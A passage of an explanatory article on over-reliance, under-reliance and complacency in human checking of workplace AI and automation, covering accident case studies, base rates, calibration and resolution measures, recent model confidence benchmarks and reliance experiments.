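# Over-reliance on and Rejection of AI at Work: Calibration, Complacency and Fatigue

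## Background: people who check the work of machines

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) at work means accepting a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, more often than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. Under-reliance means ignoring or rejecting the output too often by the same standard. Both mistakes arise when a machine does all or part of a job and a person has to decide whether the machine did it properly. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, described both in pilots, sailors and train drivers decades before offices began using chatbots, and much of the vocabulary used today comes from their work.

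### From doing to supervising

The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a definition of automation as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do or could conceivably do. This covers both an autopilot and a program that sorts email. Automation seldom removes the operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. This new job is usually called supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

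A clerk who handles supplier invoices might read each one, match it to an order, pick a budget code and type in the amount, and in doing so notice that the plumber has billed twice. If the firm then buys software that reads, matches and codes the invoices, the clerk gets a queue of finished entries to approve. The clerk can now get through many more invoices but sees much less of each one. Catching errors like the double bill becomes the clerk's main task, and the clerk has to look for them deliberately instead of noticing them while typing. Bainbridge made a similar observation about process plants, where operators who control by hand notice odd readings in the variables they are using but may easily overlook changes in the others.

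Pilots went through the same change earlier. Olson, reviewing research on cockpit automation for the US Air Force, divides the modern pilot's role into instructing the automated systems, monitoring them and intervening, and errors can occur in each part. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) recounts a December 1995 accident that involved a mistaken instruction. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali, Colombia. They typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali into the flight computer and chose the first match on the list, which was a beacon at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind the aircraft. The computer began a turn towards Bogotá, as instructed, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

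### Four forms of workplace AI

Office workers encounter AI in roughly four forms, and "checking" means something different in each. The invoice clerk could see all four in one morning.

An alert is a signal that something may need attention, such as a mark on an invoice that looks fraudulent. A clerk checks the alert by investigating whether the invoice is in fact fraudulent. The harder part of the work is deciding whether to look at any of the hundreds of invoices the software didn't mark, with nothing on the screen to prompt a check.

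A recommendation, such as to reject or pay an invoice, is a proposed answer to a question that the worker still has to settle. Checking it means weighing the evidence and seeing whether it leads to the same answer. A clerk who reads the recommendation first and then looks for reasons to agree has not fully checked it.

When software writes a whole draft, such as a letter disputing a charge or a summary of a contract, the clerk has to check each figure and claim against its source, rather than accept or refuse a single answer. The clerk also has to work out what the draft leaves out. Good prose doesn't help the clerk find errors, because a wrong sum can look just as tidy on the page.

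An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as opening files, sending messages and moving money, and stops at some of them to ask permission. Checking an agent means judging an action before it happens, perhaps from a one-line description, and knowing enough about the earlier steps to tell whether the request makes sense. Someone, often not the person checking, has also decided which steps need no permission. Speed makes checking harder. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more dimensions, the supervisor cannot follow the decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

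Aviation research uses a scale close to this list, and a review by the US research organisation MITRE reproduces the version that Endsley and Kiris used in 1995. Its levels are manual work; decision support, where the system advises; "consensual" operation, where the system acts once the operator agrees; "monitored" operation, where the system acts unless the operator objects; and full automation. A recommendation belongs under decision support, and an agent that requests permission for a step is consensual at that step. Moving from consensual to monitored operation may take only one change of setting in the software, but a clerk who is not paying attention then lets everything through instead of holding everything up.

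### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for failures in how people and automation work together come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), by the psychologist Parasuraman and the industrial researcher Riley.

*Use*, in their sense, means an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. On Metrorail, the underground railway of Washington, D.C., for example, trains normally drove themselves while a driver watched, but until November 1995 the control centre could let a driver switch to manual in bad weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes this arrangement in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

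*Misuse* is over-reliance, as in the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, described by Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003). The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Shortly after departure, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal because the antenna had come away from its cable. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by that estimate until the ship ran aground the next day. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the ship was then about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, and also faulted the cruise line.

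People who sensibly trust a good instrument will sometimes get a bad outcome, so a bad outcome alone does not prove misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore define the terms by what a rational decision maker would do, which is to rely on the aid when doing so brings the greater gain or the smaller loss, and otherwise ignore it. Misuse is relying on the aid when one should have ignored it, and disuse is ignoring it when one should have relied on it. By that test, the officers' error was to skip an easy comparison. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which uses land-based radio signals and could have given them a second position to compare with the first.

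*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. In January 1987 a set of Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 miles an hour. Sixteen people died. The locomotive cab had a whistle to warn the driver when the signals became more restrictive, but somebody had muted it with duct tape. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) notes that the whistle, which had to be loud and shrill to carry over the engine, could be irritating. Investigators never established who applied the tape or when. The tape deprived the crew of a warning they badly needed, but it was only a contributing factor. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's impairment from marijuana, together with the lack of any device to stop the train automatically.

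Disuse can occur without an alarm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use the word *abuse* for cases where designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator may have no part in this decision, and is left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't cover. Edwards made a similar complaint twenty years earlier, in a passage quoted by MITRE (2021), writing that there had been little or no systematic attempt to design automatic systems around the needs and limits of human performance. Wiener and Curry, writing for NASA in 1980, thought the question about any flight-deck function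 was no longer whether engineers could automate it but whether they should.

On 17 November 1995 the superintendent of Metrorail's control centre issued a notice that forbade controllers to authorise manual driving except in an emergency. The railway's own safety office had no role in the change. Trains overran station platforms 14 times between 1 November and the day of the notice, and 49 times in the remaining 13 days of the month, although less than half as much rain fell in the second period. (Two short periods prove little, and the count does not separate automatic from manual running.) During a snowstorm on the night of 6 January 1996, trains were sliding past platforms. One controller said he asked several times for permission to let drivers take over and was refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them.

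Train T-111 stopped one car's length too far forward at Rockville. In that position, it lost its assigned speed limit, and the system defaulted to the maximum of 75 miles an hour. The driver reported this by radio, but the control centre told him to stay in automatic. At the next station, the end of the line, the train slid past the platform and struck a parked train, killing the driver. Another controller told investigators that he had worried about the speed but had not felt able to "put my job on the line" by ordering manual control. The NTSB found that the probable cause lay with the transit authority's management and board.

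Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the Metrorail case shows how it can lead to misuse. The driver and the controller both had doubts about the speed, but anyone who read the radio log without knowing about the notice would see them relying on a system that was visibly failing, and would call it misuse. Retraining them to be more sceptical would have done little good while the notice was in force. Abuse usually leads to disuse through false alarms.

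### Hits, misses and the base rate

A system that watches for a problem can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It scores a hit when it raises an alarm and the problem is real, and a correct silence when it raises none and nothing is wrong. A false alarm is an alarm without a problem, and a miss is a problem without an alarm. Suppose the clerk's software screens 1,000 invoices for fraud, with these invented results:

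| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 882 correct silences | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose software screens 1,000 invoices, 20 of which are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the honest invoices. A clerk who opens the 116 flagged invoices will find that 98 are honest. Only about 16% of the alarms are true, a share known as the positive predictive value. This share is low because of the base rate, which is how often the thing one is looking for occurs among all cases. Here it is 2%, and there are so many honest invoices that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than hits. If 200 of the 1,000 invoices were fraudulent, the same software would produce 180 hits and 80 false alarms, and 69% of its alarms would be true.

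An overall accuracy figure does not show any of this. The software in the table judges 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would judge 980 correctly but miss all 20 invoices that should raise one.

Lowering the threshold at which the alarm goes off brings fewer misses but more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to thresholds that designers chose without considering the base rate. The threshold at which the machine performs best by itself also may not be the best one for the machine and its operator together, as Sorkin and Woods found in a 1985 analysis cited by Dzindolet and colleagues.

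The table also gives "more often than the stakes warrant" a definite meaning. Suppose investigating an invoice takes ten minutes and always reveals a fraud if there is one, and the clerk's time costs $40 an hour. Investigating the 116 alarms then costs about $43 per fraud found, and investigating the 884 silent cases costs about $2,950 per fraud found. If a typical fraud loses the firm $500, the clerk should investigate every alarm and leave the silent cases alone; skipping the alarms would be disuse, however tiresome they are. At a firm with the same software and error rates where a typical fraud loses $50,000, leaving the silent cases alone would be misuse.

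Both failures do harm, but the harm from over-reliance is easier to see. When people rely too much, errors get through, and someone eventually discovers the missing money or the grounded ship. When people rely too little, they lose help that they already have. A clerk who has stopped opening the alarms will pay all 20 fraudulent invoices, including the 18 that the software found, and if the frauds are never discovered, the firm may conclude that the software was useless. A manager can't cure one failure by ordering the other. Telling the clerk to also check every case that raised no alarm would catch the last two frauds, but it would take another 147 hours, which the firm bought the software to save.

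## Calibration: stated confidence, actual accuracy and how far people rely

The invoice clerk could decide which cases to investigate because the table gave the software's error rates. Most workers have no such table and must rely on their own opinion of the system and any confidence it displays. The system may display more confidence than its accuracy justifies, or the worker may trust it too much or too little. Even a worker who judges the system's overall accuracy correctly may accept its output in cases where it is wrong. Researchers measure these failures separately because fixing one may not fix the others.

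### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude in which a person expects someone or something to help with their aims, although the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if the help fails. Reliance is what the person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still best. The Metrorail driver who reported his doubts about the speed but stayed in automatic mode also relied without much trust.

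Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Trust has low resolution when it hardly varies with capability, as when a clerk trusts software that is right 70% of the time almost as much as software that is right 99% of the time. Specificity describes whether trust attaches to particular functions and occasions or to the system as a whole. A clerk with specific trust might accept the software's reading of typed totals, doubt its reading of handwritten ones, and doubt both in the week after an update.

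Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, and questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Staff reports of high trust in a new tool are therefore weak evidence for or against over-reliance.

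### Expected calibration error

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it marks as 80% likely to be right are in fact right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

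ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose the invoice software gives 100 budget codes a confidence of 90%, and 75 of them are right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 60%, and 55 of those are right. The gap is 0.15 in the 90% band and 0.05 in the 60% band. Each band holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

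The formula ignores the direction of each gap. If 65 rather than 55 of the codes marked 60% were right, the software's confidence would be too low there and too high at 90%, but the ECE would still be 0.10. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the number of bands.

### Why calibration is not enough

A system that gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores don't help a worker decide which answers to check. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, they have the same score as the other 800. With only these scores to go on, the worker can check all the drafts, none of them or a random sample.

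Another system might also be right on 800 of 1,000 drafts, but mark half of them 95% and half 65%. If 475 of the drafts marked 95% and 325 of those marked 65% are right, its ECE is zero too. But a worker who checks only the drafts marked 65% will find 175 of the 200 bad ones with half the effort of checking every draft.

Unlike the constant system, this system has resolution, meaning that its confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure of resolution is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If ties count as half, the constant system scores 0.5 and the system with two levels scores about 0.73.

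A signal can also have useful resolution and terrible calibration. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a language model stated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%, so anyone who took the stated chances literally would have been badly misled. The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated in the 80–89% range and only 2 of the 42 it had rated in the 50–59% range, and the AUC was 0.71. Someone with time to check only a few of the proofs would do well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

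Poor calibration is in one respect easier to correct than a lack of information in the scores. A firm that keeps records can learn that a stated 62% from a given system means about 10%, and relabel the scores. Relabelling can't add information that the scores lack, and it works only while the size and direction of the error stay the same. Measurements from 2026 suggest that they often don't.

### How well current models state their confidence

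In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), of the company Toryx, tested six leading models on a task close to office work. Each model answered 41 questions about an artificial archive of financial documents, three times each, and rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. Its average confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 83%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.16. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence ratings, and its ECE works out at about 0.05. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, as real folders do, the answers that Fable 5 rated at 90 or above had an average confidence of 93.5% and were right 89% of the time.

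These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong for reasons such as an unlisted date format. A provisional rescoring reduced the share of all wrong answers in the full folder that carried a confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%, which still leaves a worker with many confident errors to find.

Models can be either overconfident or underconfident on medical questions. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that the confidence of GPT-6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on rheumatology examination questions, according to *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 on one language version and 0.062 on the other. These errors are small, but underconfidence can still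 lead to unnecessary review. A rule that sent every answer with confidence below 90% to a human reviewer would have held back 82 answers, of which only seven were wrong.

Newer or more accurate models are not always better calibrated. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, all since superseded, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, ranged from 0.067 for a version of GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a higher ECE than the less accurate Claude Opus 4.6. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any of the models.

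Resolution can fail altogether on an unfamiliar kind of task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six models judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. With three of the models, a manager who sent only the low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have been sending the more accurate ones. This was one narrow task that few offices need done, but the confidence scores would have looked no different from useful ones.

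Declining to answer is the crudest way for a model to signal low confidence, and models have become much better at it. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives an overall score from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025 that the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. It now lists GPT-6 Astra at 44. The most accurate model is still not the best at declining questions it would get wrong. On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so a model can keep it low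 by refusing often. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

### What users think the model knows

Most users see an answer and a supporting explanation, but never a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured what people infer from such explanations. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible responses.

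With the models' default explanations, people's estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about likely errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

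Another experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that opened with "I am not sure" and more confident in one that opened with "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer (for GPT-3.5, a median of 115 words rather than 34), but the extra length did not help them judge whether the answer was correct. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps but did not make people's own answers more accurate.

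Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People who overestimated their accuracy may have had a reasonable idea of how such models do on ordinary questions. This does not explain the low AUC, because a person who guesses ten points too high on every answer can still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are old. A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), suggests that explanations still do little to help people catch errors. People overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance.

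### Whether people rely in the right cases

To find out whether advice changed a decision, one has to know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to judge a case, then show them the AI's advice, then let them revise. Each step can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations:

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Name of the outcome |
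|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted |

They leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's first judgement, because the final decision is then not enough to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Older measures use only the advice and the final decision. Raees and Papangelis explain that these measures therefore count the bottom row as over-reliance, although the person would have made the same mistake alone.

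The remaining rows give two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first judgement was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first judgement when it was right and the advice is wrong. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's advice, and half also saw the words that had influenced it. Without this explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. With it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance, at 69.5%, did not change significantly. Without the explanation, people switched in 29.6% of the cases where the advice was right and 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong, much as they would have if they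 had switched at random. The researchers were therefore too generous in taking the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The switching rates differed noticeably only with the explanation, at 38.9% when the advice was right and 30.5% when it was wrong.

Anything that makes people follow advice more often will tend to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so each measure is misleading on its own. For example, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

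### Bad luck and bad judgement

A deeper objection to the grid is that it grades decisions by how they turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes this "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was a good policy given what the person could know.

Suppose a clerk and the software disagree about whether to pay 100 invoices, so that exactly one of them is right each time. The software is right on 90% of the 60 typed invoices and 30% of the 40 handwritten ones. A clerk who knows these rates, and can find out nothing more, should follow the software on every typed invoice and overrule it on every handwritten one. That yields 54 + 28 = 82 right decisions, and no policy does better. Yet the clerk follows wrong advice 6 times and rejects right advice 12 times, and so scores only about 82% on each measure. These 18 cases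 appear in the grid as errors of reliance, even though the clerk made the best possible choice each time given what could be known.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) answer the objection by changing the standard. They define reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision maker who knows the probabilities and maximizes expected payoff, which is 60% here. They call any higher level over-reliance and any lower level under-reliance.

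They then divide a person's loss relative to the rational decision maker into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. A clerk who follows the software on all the typed invoices and on 20 of the handwritten ones gets 74 right, and the eight lost decisions are all due to over-reliance. Discrimination loss comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. A clerk who follows the software exactly 60 times, but on 45 typed invoices and 15 handwritten ones, gets 64 right, compared with 66 for accepting everything the software proposed.

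The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no improvement, and the experimenters suspected that these had made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than the rational decision maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so warning people to trust the AI less would have barely improved their performance.

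One difficulty with this approach is estimating what the rational decision maker could have known. When every case is different, as with passages of text, the main calculation by Guo and colleagues in effect assumes that the rational decision maker knows how each case turned out. That standard is far too demanding, and it counts luck, which the approach was meant to exclude, as discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions hold under a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases together.

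The decision-theoretic standard also casts doubt on the severe under-reliance that Schemmer and colleagues reported in the hotel study. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, while participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Unless participants could tell which advice was good, it made sense to keep to their own judgement. Most evidence of this kind also comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

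### The jagged frontier

It is hard to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones partly because a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find difficult. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged frontier", in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

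Some consultants did 18 small tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, all of which the researchers judged GPT-4 could do. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality than those without it. Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, by making the figures misleading without details from the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

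These were professionals working on their own kind of problem. A favourable opinion of GPT-4 based on the shoe tasks would have been correct for those tasks but wrong for the brand case. In Lee and See's terms, such trust lacks specificity. The 19 points are not an estimate of how much AI lowers accuracy on hard tasks in general, since they come from one case designed so that one model would fail.

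Later writers sometimes define the frontier differently. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) cites the experiment as showing more failures near the edge of the user's expertise, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues defined the frontier by what the model could do. The user's expertise matters because it affects whether anyone notices when a task is beyond the model's ability.

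Newer models can handle harder tasks, but their abilities are still uneven. In the tests by Sánchez, all six models correctly answered every question that took two linked look-ups when the folder held only the relevant documents. On questions that took five look-ups, with irrelevant documents mixed in, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. A consultant could perhaps have predicted that drop, but the results of a separate quiz on reading charts would have been harder to predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.6% of the one-step questions and 92.6% of the two-step questions right, while the other five models in the quiz made no mistakes on the one-step questions. A worker who checked only Gemini's answers to the harder questions would have missed its errors on the easier ones.

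## Complacency: too little checking of a machine that usually works

Someone who knows how accurate a system is, and roughly where it goes wrong, still has to decide how often to check it. Automation researchers call it complacency when people check too seldom. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives a standard definition: a person responsible for monitoring an automated system monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance observably suffers, usually because the person misses a failure or notices it late.

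The officers of the Royal Majesty fit the definition. They were responsible for the ship's position, they skipped an easy comparison with a second receiver, and the ship ran aground. The clerk who leaves the unflagged invoices alone, at a firm where a typical fraud costs $500, does not fit it, because checking them would cost more than it saved and no sensible standard requires it. Because the third part of the definition requires visible harm, a clerk who skips checks that the firm does require does not fit it either in a month when the software happens to make no mistakes, even though the habit is the same as in a month when skipping them causes harm.

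Complacency differs from trust. A clerk can trust the software and still check it because the auditors insist, or distrust it and skip the checks because there are 300 invoices in the queue. Older definitions did not separate the two. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes one from the ASRS, the incident-reporting scheme for American pilots, that begins with "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance". An investigator applying this definition has to know how self-satisfied the crew were.

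People who miss failures are often working hard on something else, so complacency is not the same as laziness. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. People lost track of their situation mainly by failing to monitor it, most often because another task distracted them. An earlier example is the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, where the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

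Boredom is harder to separate from complacency. In a 2001 experiment that Gawron also describes, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students two questionnaires. One measured their potential for complacency by asking about their confidence in and reliance on everyday machines, and the other measured how easily they got bored. The two scores correlated at 0.596, so they shared about 36% of their variation. Students with above-median complacency scores also did worse at monitoring an automated system while they worked on two other tasks. So temperament seems to matter, and people prone to boredom may be more at risk. But boredom doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the best-known experiment on complacency found that people monitored better when they had nothing else to do.

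### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person did a tracking task and managed the fuel supply manually while also watching the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. An automated routine did most of the monitoring, but it missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch.

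The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions that it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of the automation's failures, while those whose routine had variable reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

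In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. Detection was then nearly perfect, whether the reliability was constant or variable, so people could evidently see the failures when they were looking. The result also counts against boredom as the main cause of missed failures, since watching gauges with nothing else to do is very dull.

Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed this and later research, therefore explain complacency by attention. When a person has several jobs and a machine is handling one of them, the person attends to the manual jobs at the expense of checking the machine. They report that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. The explanation fits office work well, because firms usually buy an AI system so that staff can do something else at the same time.

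The 1993 result concerns automation whose reliability stayed constant, and the constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor. It is therefore misleading to summarise the result, as is sometimes done, as showing that reliable machines make people careless. People whose automation kept changing in reliability had a continuing reason to check it, whereas the others could settle into a habit. The 33% figure also doesn't predict how many failures an office worker would miss, because it comes from volunteers in a short simulation in which the automation failed repeatedly, and most real systems fail much less often.

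In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple visual watching task. People doing all three tasks were worse at monitoring for the automation failure than for engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than if it came in the last ten. The group with the simple watching task declined in the same way, even though they had no other tasks to distract them. Part of what looks like complacency may therefore be the difficulty of watching for something rare, which tires people whether or not a machine is involved.

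Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency in an earlier experiment and did not find it. Participants watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. Overall, participants with the aid detected the conflicts about as well as those without it. Two failures per person is limited evidence, but the null result agrees with the second experiment of 1993, since these participants also had only one task.

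### How much checking is enough

All these experiments counted the failures that people caught or missed. They did not measure how often people looked, though complacency by definition requires looking too seldom. Moray and Inagaki therefore raised the serious objection that a miss alone does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even the best schedule leaves each one unwatched for a time, and a failure that comes and goes in that time will be missed. Showing that a person was complacent requires stating an optimal rate of checking and showing that the person checked less often than that.

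They also thought the word "complacency" was unfair, because the fault may lie in poor system design. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," they wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, scored each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best way was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to other researchers' published results. People with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than other participants, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to a machine that works. Bagheri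 and Jamieson therefore concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

The optimal rate in a simulator takes some modelling, but for a queue of separate outputs, like the clerk's invoices, the calculation is short. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one.
- L is the cost of an error that gets through.
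- c is the cost of making the check.

Without a check, the expected loss on each output is p × L. With a check, the worker pays c for certain and still misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs. Suppose that a check finds 60% of errors, an error costs $500, and a check costs $4 of the clerk's time. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6, and the clerk should make it. If 1% are wrong, it prevents an expected loss of only $3, and the clerk should not. The answer changes at an error rate of about 1.3%. Over 1,000 outputs, the totals are:

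| Share of outputs that are wrong | Total cost if the clerk checks none | Total cost if the clerk checks all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $6,000 |

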